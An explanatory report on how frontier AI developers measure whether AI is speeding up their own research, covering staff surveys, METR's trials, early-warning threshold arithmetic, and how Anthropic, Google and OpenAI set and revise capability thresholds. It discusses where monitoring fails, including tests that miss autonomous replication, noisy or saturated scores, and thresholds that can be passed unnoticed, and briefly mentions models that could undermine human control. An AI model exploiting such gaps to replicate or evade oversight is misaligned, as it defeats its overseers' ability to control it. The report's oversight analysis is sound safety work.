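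Some of the extra code also does things that nobody much needed. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as code to chart how the tasks in a project depend on one another, or to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) similarly found that, among programmers more widely, AI raised coding activity far more than it raised the number of software releases.

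A company that tracked only its code output would get an early but poor signal. Anthropic's code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but METR estimated that the company's pace of progress in October was only about double its earlier pace.

### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. In October, staff voted with emoji in informal polls on the company's Slack, and according to Brinsa, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

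These results don't show that the labour uplift tripled in seven months. The March figure is a median for output, while the October figure is an average for speed. If nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the median is 4 and the average is 12. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to vote. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. Even if 12 were accurate, progress would have sped up by much less than that, because experiments also need chips.

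Even correct answers to questions about speed can mislead. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one day that would have taken ten days by hand. The researcher worked ten times as fast on that job. But if the chart is worth no more than half a day of ordinary research, the company would have gained more from a normal day's work.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR considers value much closer to what matters for AI research, although people find it harder to judge.

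Some of the answers about value were probably also too high. Seven people answered ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so respondents may also have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about METR's earlier evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

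### What happened when METR timed developers

That evidence came from a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved too much for the slowdown itself to be a guide to current models.

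METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, supplying more than 800 tasks in total.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
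| 47 newcomers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include no effect from AI, but METR thinks the trial probably underestimated how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

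Leaving out the jobs where AI helps most can make the measured saving much smaller than the real one. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save one hour on each of eight jobs and nine hours on each of the other two. Across all ten, it would save 26% of the time. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the researchers would measure a saving of only eight hours out of 80, or 10%.

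METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more developers. Some of those who took part ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long each task had taken.

In early 2025, a company that believed its staff would have credited AI with a speed-up that didn't exist, which could have led to a false alarm. Relying on the late-2025 trial could have caused a company to miss a real speed-up, because the trial lacked the tasks on which AI helped most. A company also can't correct its developers' estimates by subtracting the roughly 40 percentage points by which developers overestimated AI's help in 2025. People have more experience with AI now, and METR has not published a newer trial that shows whether they still misjudge it by as much.

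Better surveys could reduce some of these errors. METR advises AI companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to question managers or productivity specialists rather than rely on individual researchers. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. If the same people answer again then, METR can at least check their forecasts against their later estimates.

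### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also uses Claude's ratings of its own work to estimate how much of the company's AI research Claude leads rather than assists with. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, the figure reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

If a newer Claude gives AI more credit than an older one would for the same work, the share could rise without any change in the research. Anthropic could guard against this by having the current model rate the February tasks again, and by asking people to rate some of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

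The share of tasks that Claude leads also differs from the speedup it produces. If Claude finished its 26% of the tasks instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the old time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 50% it would go twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 95% twenty times. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the tasks that people lead, or smaller, if people would not have done some of the tasks that Claude leads.

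This pattern makes the share more useful as a warning of full automation than as a measure of current speed. The share can rise a long way before research gets much faster, and later rises of a few points can matter a great deal. If the share climbed gradually, the company would have some notice.

Two figures are too few to predict how much notice the data would give. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps growing by about four percentage points a month, it will reach half in about February 2027. If the share kept doubling as fast as it did between February and August, it would already have reached half by the end of September. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating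 it fully by the end of that year.

The share also depends on how much staff trust the models. A new model might be able to lead half the research on its first day, but staff would start by giving it small jobs and checking the results. The 26% share in August therefore reflects what staff were willing to delegate by then, and the models may have been capable of more.

### How fast the finished models improve

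The most direct evidence of whether AI is helping a company build better models is the models themselves. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests. This is the difference between progress hardly changing and nearly tripling. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later rise look bigger than it was. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

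METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it, so it could include models the company never released. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Outsiders who wait for releases therefore learn later than the company does and may reach a different conclusion about the same period.

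Careful checking adds further delay. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but the review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. At the recent pace, time horizons would have almost doubled in that time.

### What real work adds

Despite these delays, productivity data can reveal abilities that tests miss. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two to three days. Test designers would struggle to reproduce a situation like this, with vague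 instructions and thousands of live jobs.

Output also can't saturate the way a test does, because a company can always produce better models or produce them sooner. The exception is the AI-led share, which can't exceed 100%.

These strengths apply only to work that the company wants done. Companies don't ask models to rent servers with stolen money and keep copies of themselves running, so a company could have excellent productivity data and learn nothing about autonomous replication. The data also reveal an ability only after people have relied on it, and by then the model may already have helped to train its successor.

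### Measures that could give earlier notice

Testing a new model on the company's own research before most staff have access can shorten the wait. Anthropic already runs one such test for every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

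Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a gain in real training speed, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Comparing models is more useful, since each starts from the same code. But people chose the goal and the measure of success, so the test can't show whether Claude would choose a worthwhile experiment.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring that kind of judgement. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

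Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so those figures don't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. On 127 other moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The method still has some of the realism of productivity data, and Anthropic can give the same moments to a new model on the day it is ready, without waiting for staff to adopt the model.

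Anthropic has also given AI agents a whole research problem, finding out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Working for a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing power, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's best. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

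None of these tests measures how much faster people would work with the model, but a company could measure this by running a short randomised trial before general access, giving some researchers the new model and the others the previous one. Staff who would refuse to work without AI might agree to keep using the previous model, which would avoid much of the selection that spoiled METR's second trial. The company could then multiply the results for successive models. If each of four models made people 1.3 times as productive as the one before, the combined gain would be 1.3⁴, or about 2.9. Errors would multiply too, so if all four trials overestimated the gain by 10%, the combined estimate would be 46% too high.

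Some changes in real work should also appear before finished results do. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time, which can change well before their experiments lead to a better model. In Kwa's calculations, if researchers used to spend half their time on code and now produce eight times as much of it, the share of their time spent coding might have fallen to 17% or risen to 83%, depending on how easily code can replace other work. If it had fallen, they would be spending most of their time on work that AI could not yet speed up, and the company would know where to look for the next acceleration.

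An early measure, such as a 52-fold result on the training-code test, is hard to interpret until Anthropic knows what happened when people used a model with that score. The company can compare each model's early results with the code, staff estimates and finished models that followed, and use the pattern to judge the next model before deploying it. But it has only a handful of models to learn from, and the pattern could change once AI leads most of the research.

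## Can early-warning thresholds make up for noise and delay?

Developers can't make their tests exact or put safeguards in place overnight, but they can start sooner. An early-warning threshold is a level of ability below the dangerous one. When a model reaches it, the developer starts preparing safeguards for a later model that may be dangerous. Similarly, a town that needs two days to stack sandbags sounds the alarm at the level the river usually passes two days before it overflows.

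### How low should the warning be?

Suppose a company tests its best model every three months and needs six months to put safeguards in place, while its models' time horizon doubles every four months. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes the safeguards six months after that. In those nine months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If the dangerous level is a time horizon of 100 hours, the warning level should be set at 100/4.8, or about 21 hours.

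Tests can also understate what a model can do. If a score may be too low by a factor of two, a model that scores 21 hours could really have a time horizon of 42, and the company would have lost four months of preparation. To allow for this, it has to halve the warning level, to about a tenth of the dangerous one. In general:

*margin = 2^((I + R)/T) × e*

- **I** is the interval between tests.
- **R** is the time the company needs to respond.
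- **T** is the doubling time.
- **e** is the allowance for error, the largest factor by which a test might understate the model.

The warning level is the dangerous level divided by the margin. The table shows where it falls for a danger at 100 hours.

| Case | Growth before safeguards are ready | Warning if tests are accurate | Warning if scores may be half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4.8× | 21 hours | 11 hours |
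| Tests every month | 3.4× | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Response in three months | 2.8× | 35 hours | 18 hours |
| Tests every six months | 8× | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| Doubling time of two months | 23× | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The last row is the most worrying, because progress could speed up after a company had set its warning correctly. With a warning at 21 hours and a doubling time of two months, models would reach 100 hours four and a half months after the warning level. If three of those months passed before the next test, the company would have six weeks left to do six months of work. A fixed margin is least reliable for AI research automation, because that capability is the most likely to shorten the doubling time, and the effects of missing it could compound.

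To allow for this, Google says it may test more often, or adjust its warning levels, if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. Developers can also schedule tests by growth instead of by date. In 2024, Anthropic decided to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective scale (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) or six months of improvements after a model's main training. If effective scale grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the pace doubles, it takes less than four, so tests automatically become more frequent, but the time needed to build safeguards doesn't shrink in the same way.

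Allowing for a factor of two in error may also be too little. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was five and a half times its estimate. Allowing for that much error would raise the margin in the first example to a factor of about 26, so the warning threshold for a danger at 100 hours would have to be set below four hours.

No allowance can make up for a test that fails to detect an ability at all. If a blocked payment page makes every replication attempt fail, the model scores zero, below any warning level. The formula also assumes steady growth, but ability rises in steps with each new model. The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about five hours to 12 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A model that improved more than fivefold on its predecessor could pass the warning and dangerous levels at once. Testing partly trained versions reduces this risk, and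 OpenAI plans to do so when its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development.

### The warning levels developers have chosen

Developers have used several designs, which lead to very different actions.

| Design | What sets it off | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: replication threshold | Early abilities to replicate and adapt autonomously | Stronger safeguards, automatically |
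| Anthropic, from October 2024: checkpoint | Software tasks that take people several hours | More tests and faster preparation of safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026: "observe or expect" | A doubled rate of progress, already seen or expected, plausibly due in large part to automation | The full safeguards for AI research automation |
| Google: alert threshold | Signs that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment | An expert assessment and a response plan |
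| OpenAI: High, below Critical | AI help worth a mid-career engineer for every researcher | High-standard security and progress on the safeguards for Critical |

Anthropic originally chose replication as a trigger partly to have a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that replication abilities at the levels it first considered did not warrant its next tier of safeguards. It therefore turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would no longer require those safeguards, but the company would still have to prepare for them.

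In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine exactly how large a buffer should be. It also replaced its three-month testing schedule with the six-month one because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

Both reasons are sensible, but they conflict. In the example, testing every six months instead of every three raises the necessary margin from 4.8 to 8. More thorough tests could make up for this if they reduced the possible error from a factor of two to about 1.2. But unless the company states its buffer, outsiders can't check whether testing less often but more thoroughly was worthwhile.

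A company can avoid some of this conflict by running cheap tests often and expensive ones only when the cheap ones raise concern. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with low-cost tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds set below the hazardous levels. Google similarly uses lighter versions of its tests to check whether an updated model is still below the dangerous level.

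Anthropic's current policy has no separate early-warning threshold for AI research, although the company writes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". The word "expect" in the policy already allows some early warning. If Anthropic forecast in January that its rate of progress would double by July, it could count the threshold as met in January and gain six months. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead the company should look or how confident it must be, so two careful assessors could read the same forecast and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

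Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the dangerous level, which could be too late. If an alert came at 80% of the dangerous time horizon, and time horizons doubled every four months, models would reach the dangerous level in only about five weeks. The intended gap may be larger, since Google also wants alerts to come early enough that a model couldn't reach the dangerous level between assessments, but the framework gives no figure.

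OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds differ in kind, so the gap between them can't be expressed as a single multiple. Cybersecurity offers one estimate of the gap in time. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and about six months later, in early August, it could no longer rule out Critical. If self-improvement followed the same course, a model could approach Critical around May 2027, six months after GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold, though the gap may not be the same in both areas.

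### Does OpenAI's Critical indicator come too late?

One of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this criterion is met only after too much progress has built up. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make 30 months' progress in that time, or roughly three years' by the paper's estimate. At a doubling time of 131 days, 30 months' progress would make time horizons more than 100 times as long.

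The critique generously assumes that the pace jumps straight to five times the original and stays there. If the pace instead doubled every six months, it would reach twice the original after six months and five times after about 14. After six more months at or above that level, about 20 months in, the company would have made about 78 months' progress at the original pace. It would therefore meet Anthropic's doubling criterion about 14 months before OpenAI's, though either company would need extra time to be sure of its measurements.

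One advantage of a high bar is that a fivefold speed-up is hard to mistake for noise. The company in the previous section's example needed four months to notice that its pace had doubled, but it would need only one month to notice a fivefold speed-up.

The critique also objects that OpenAI's criterion can't be measured. OpenAI gives the improvement from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, but it has no measure for deciding whether two later models are as far apart. The critique adds that a fivefold speed-up might already be within the measurement error, citing an estimate that training algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months. That claim is too strong, because the range spans a factor of only about three. But the estimate leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, which account for much of the recent progress and are measured less well.

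OpenAI would also classify a superhuman research-scientist agent as Critical, even if it had not yet sped anything up. According to the critique, this second criterion comes late too, since it requires a model that already does research better than the best people, and OpenAI names no test for it. OpenAI's better defence is that it also requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical. The fivefold criterion would then be a backstop in case the forecasts and the High level both failed.

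The critique proposes instead that an independent body should halt development when METR's estimate of a model's time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. This threshold would be much more concrete, but it would also need an early warning. Two months is about 330 working hours, so the tenfold margin puts the warning at about 35 hours. If the best models had a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and it doubled every four months, they passed 35 hours around August. In March, METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a company's model could have passed the warning level without the company being able to tell.

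### Warnings that developers pass and redraw

A lower warning level gives staff more time to prepare, but models reach it while they are still plainly harmless. Opus 4.5 had already passed the four-hour warning level in late 2025. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the best models would not reach 100 hours until about February 2027. Staff who had prepared for over a year without seeing any danger might reasonably conclude that the warning was wrong and ignore the next one.

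Developers can also move the warning threshold. If a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds but experts judge it is still far from the dangerous level, Google's response may include resetting the threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that this model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Resetting is sensible if the test was too easy, but harmful if the experts are wrong, because the company then dismisses a correct warning.

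Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research twice in 2026, as its models were becoming much better at research. It described the April revision as mostly a clarification, with some changes of substance. In July, it decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept a company's progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic reasoned that the trend might simply continue instead of speeding up.

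This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to identify the start of a dramatic loop of self-improvement, but it makes the threshold less useful as a warning. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, a new data centre could end it, and the company would then see the full effect of an AI contribution it had decided not to count. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

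In a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz predicts that leading developers will change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will act if a model is obviously risky but technically below it. Mowshowitz thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions about releases so far. The objection is that this approach lets a company decide under commercial pressure whether a crossing counts, which advance commitments were supposed to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since nobody would adopt strict rules that could never be loosened, but wants much stronger evidence for a change made just as a model approaches the threshold.

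The required response can change too. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The critique of OpenAI's red line calls this an escape hatch. Even with those conditions, a company could spend months preparing to meet a standard and then decide not to apply it.

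Companies could make thresholds harder to move by stating in advance what evidence would justify a change, giving the decision to an outside body, and applying any looser threshold only to the next model. Anthropic already requires its board to approve changes to its policy and publishes a log of them. The log helps outsiders see when a threshold has moved, but only after the company has made the decision.

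### When nobody has prepared a response

An early warning helps only if the company uses the extra time. If a company with a nine-month margin spends four months deciding what safeguards to build, it has the same protection as a company with a five-month margin that already has a plan.

Google's framework has this weakness, because the company draws up its response plan after a model reaches the alert threshold and may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the dangerous level. Google could rehearse a pause or build secure computing clusters before an alert, even if, as it argues, it can't always predict the details of what will suit future models. The first version of the framework, which the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published in May 2024, addressed the gap more directly. If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, the laboratory would pause deployment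 or development, or use more precise tests to make sure that no model reached the dangerous level unprotected.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's default was to halt development until it had specified them. This default is safe if the company follows it, but a warning could then stop work for months, which gives managers a reason to doubt the warning.

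In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it was still planning the update, though it had already found that a model might be at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan and the attack on Hugging Face.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), several days of tests and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It immediately tightened its security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies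 and safety organisations test the model.

OpenAI confirmed 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model had reached Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have kept training and testing a Critical model under the old controls for more than three weeks. With a four-month doubling time, capability would have grown by only about 15% over those weeks. A calculation based on growth alone would therefore miss most of the benefit of acting early, which came from controlling a model that was already dangerous.

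The case also shows that an unfinished response to a lower warning level can delay work later. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February and had strengthened its protections against misuse with each release. But after six months at that level, its own research environment was still not ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

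OpenAI allowed work that met the new requirements to continue, so its response was not a complete halt. The Hugging Face attack had also prompted some of the same measures, including a two-week pause in certain training, so the warning was not their only cause. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 3 September it released the model with further safeguards, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

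Noise in a test makes a company more likely to add safeguards if its rule treats doubt as a trigger. Under an ordinary rule, the company adds safeguards if its best estimate is above the threshold, so a vague result near the threshold often leads to no action. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, it adds them if the upper end of the plausible range is above the threshold. If the danger began at 60 hours, METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 would not have triggered an ordinary rule, but its upper limit of 66 hours would have triggered the stricter one. The stricter rule also gives the company a reason to pay for better measurements, because they would allow it to avoid unnecessary safeguards.

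The rule still needs a standard for ruling out a danger. Google uses similar wording for its lower stealth level, which a model reaches when Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the policy, calls this wording vague and asks which tests would decide it. Without a clear standard, a company could avoid the trigger by declaring a danger ruled out on weak evidence.

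A very cautious company would have the opposite problem. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did in METR's quick test in June, the test can't rule anything out, and every later model would set off the warning. The safeguards would become permanent, and their burden would depend on how often the warnings are false.

A developer could also require a safety argument before every major training run instead of waiting for warnings. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when it began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from its thresholds, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Missing evidence would then delay the run instead of letting it go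 ahead. OpenAI calls its guidelines early and is still writing the framework. It has not yet shown how strong an argument would have to be when the tests behind it are as noisy as those near the threshold.

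## What happened when Anthropic neared its AI research threshold in 2026?

Anthropic's research sped up in the second half of 2026, and the company had to judge from its own noisy evidence whether it had reached its threshold. The difficult part to assess was the criterion covering a doubled rate of progress, observed or expected, if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause.

### What Anthropic published in August, and what it kept back

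METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February finding for relying on a weak staff survey and asked for evidence that would give earlier notice. In its August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic cited leading indicators, measures that change before the finished models improve. It concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic was comparing this with how fast the work would have gone without AI.

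Anthropic still rated the risk of the most serious harms as low, but higher than in its previous report. It also had a model, which it called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes this model as apparently more powerful than Mythos, so judging Anthropic's pace by its public releases would leave out its strongest work.

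The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Brinsa also quotes the private version as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR later calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

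The gap between 1.97 and 2 amounts to only about 11 days of progress a year at the old pace. But "less than two" could also mean 1.2 or 1.5. A reader who took it to mean 1.5 would have expected Anthropic to make 18 months' worth of progress in a year, when the private figure implied nearly 24.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, though it thought its models had been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster pace until July. Doubling the pace by hiring would not meet the threshold, so Anthropic had a reason for its finding that didn't depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

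### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

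METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. It relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of Anthropic's pace in October and a review of the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to the assessment's main measurement.

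The table converts METR's figures into the amount of progress, at the earlier pace, that Anthropic would have made in the 12 months to October 2026.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Progress in 12 months, at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× | 13 to 35 months |
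| Models from all developers included | 1.4× | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence too | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise | 24 months (16 to 36) |

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise only makes up for those low scores and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, in which case other companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.4 deserves less weight. The threshold is a factor of two, so a reader who accepts the first explanation would probably conclude that Anthropic was still well short of it.

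On the day of publication, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press report, which left out the qualification that these figures concern tasks with clear answers. The report described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner notes, however, that most of the researchers who worked on the question, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

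### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR's figure of about 80% is a judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Faster growth in training computing power had been ruled out, so METR used the interviews and internal data to weigh the remaining explanations, which included hiring, better ideas and AI assistance.

The 80% figure is AI's share of the extra speed. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would still have reached a pace of 1.18, so AI multiplied Anthropic's pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. If AI had caused only half the acceleration, this factor would be 1.3.

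Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends on the baseline. Its policy requires progress to be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace the company had seen without much help from AI and the pace it would expect without such help. If the second baseline allows for recent hiring and other changes, METR's central estimates put Anthropic at 1.6 times that pace, well below the required doubling. With AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet the second requirement.

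The first comparison could also lower the result. METR measured against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had kept up a pace 20% above that average for three generations of models, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 here too. But the policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the change, and 80% easily meets that requirement. Cotra, who had read only the public version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

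In METR's account, too, AI was still some distance from a self-sustaining loop. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So most of the gain in October 2026 came from people working faster with AI.

### What readers can't check

METR could say where Anthropic's redactions had affected its findings, but it could not show the evidence behind those findings. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

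Without the estimates of algorithmic progress, outsiders can't tell whether AI's share is nearer 80% or 50%. They also can't examine the evidence about bottlenecks, so they have to take METR's word that none would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. The missing forecasts matter most for the threshold, because Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling, even if it hasn't happened yet.

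Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious concern, because if the assessment had contained a method for doubling the pace of AI research, publishing it would have spread the acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. But it doesn't justify withholding the details from governments, which are not competitors. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

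Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject.

### Three versions of a share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file a prospectus describing the risks to investors. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards.

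On 2 November Anthropic amended this to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company told TechCrunch its future models might soon reach the threshold but its current ones had not.

A second amendment followed on 10 November, eight days after the first and five days after METR's reports. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. The amendment also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A company can face lawsuits over a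 risk it leaves out of a prospectus, which may help explain why the news appeared there first.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict the filing. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

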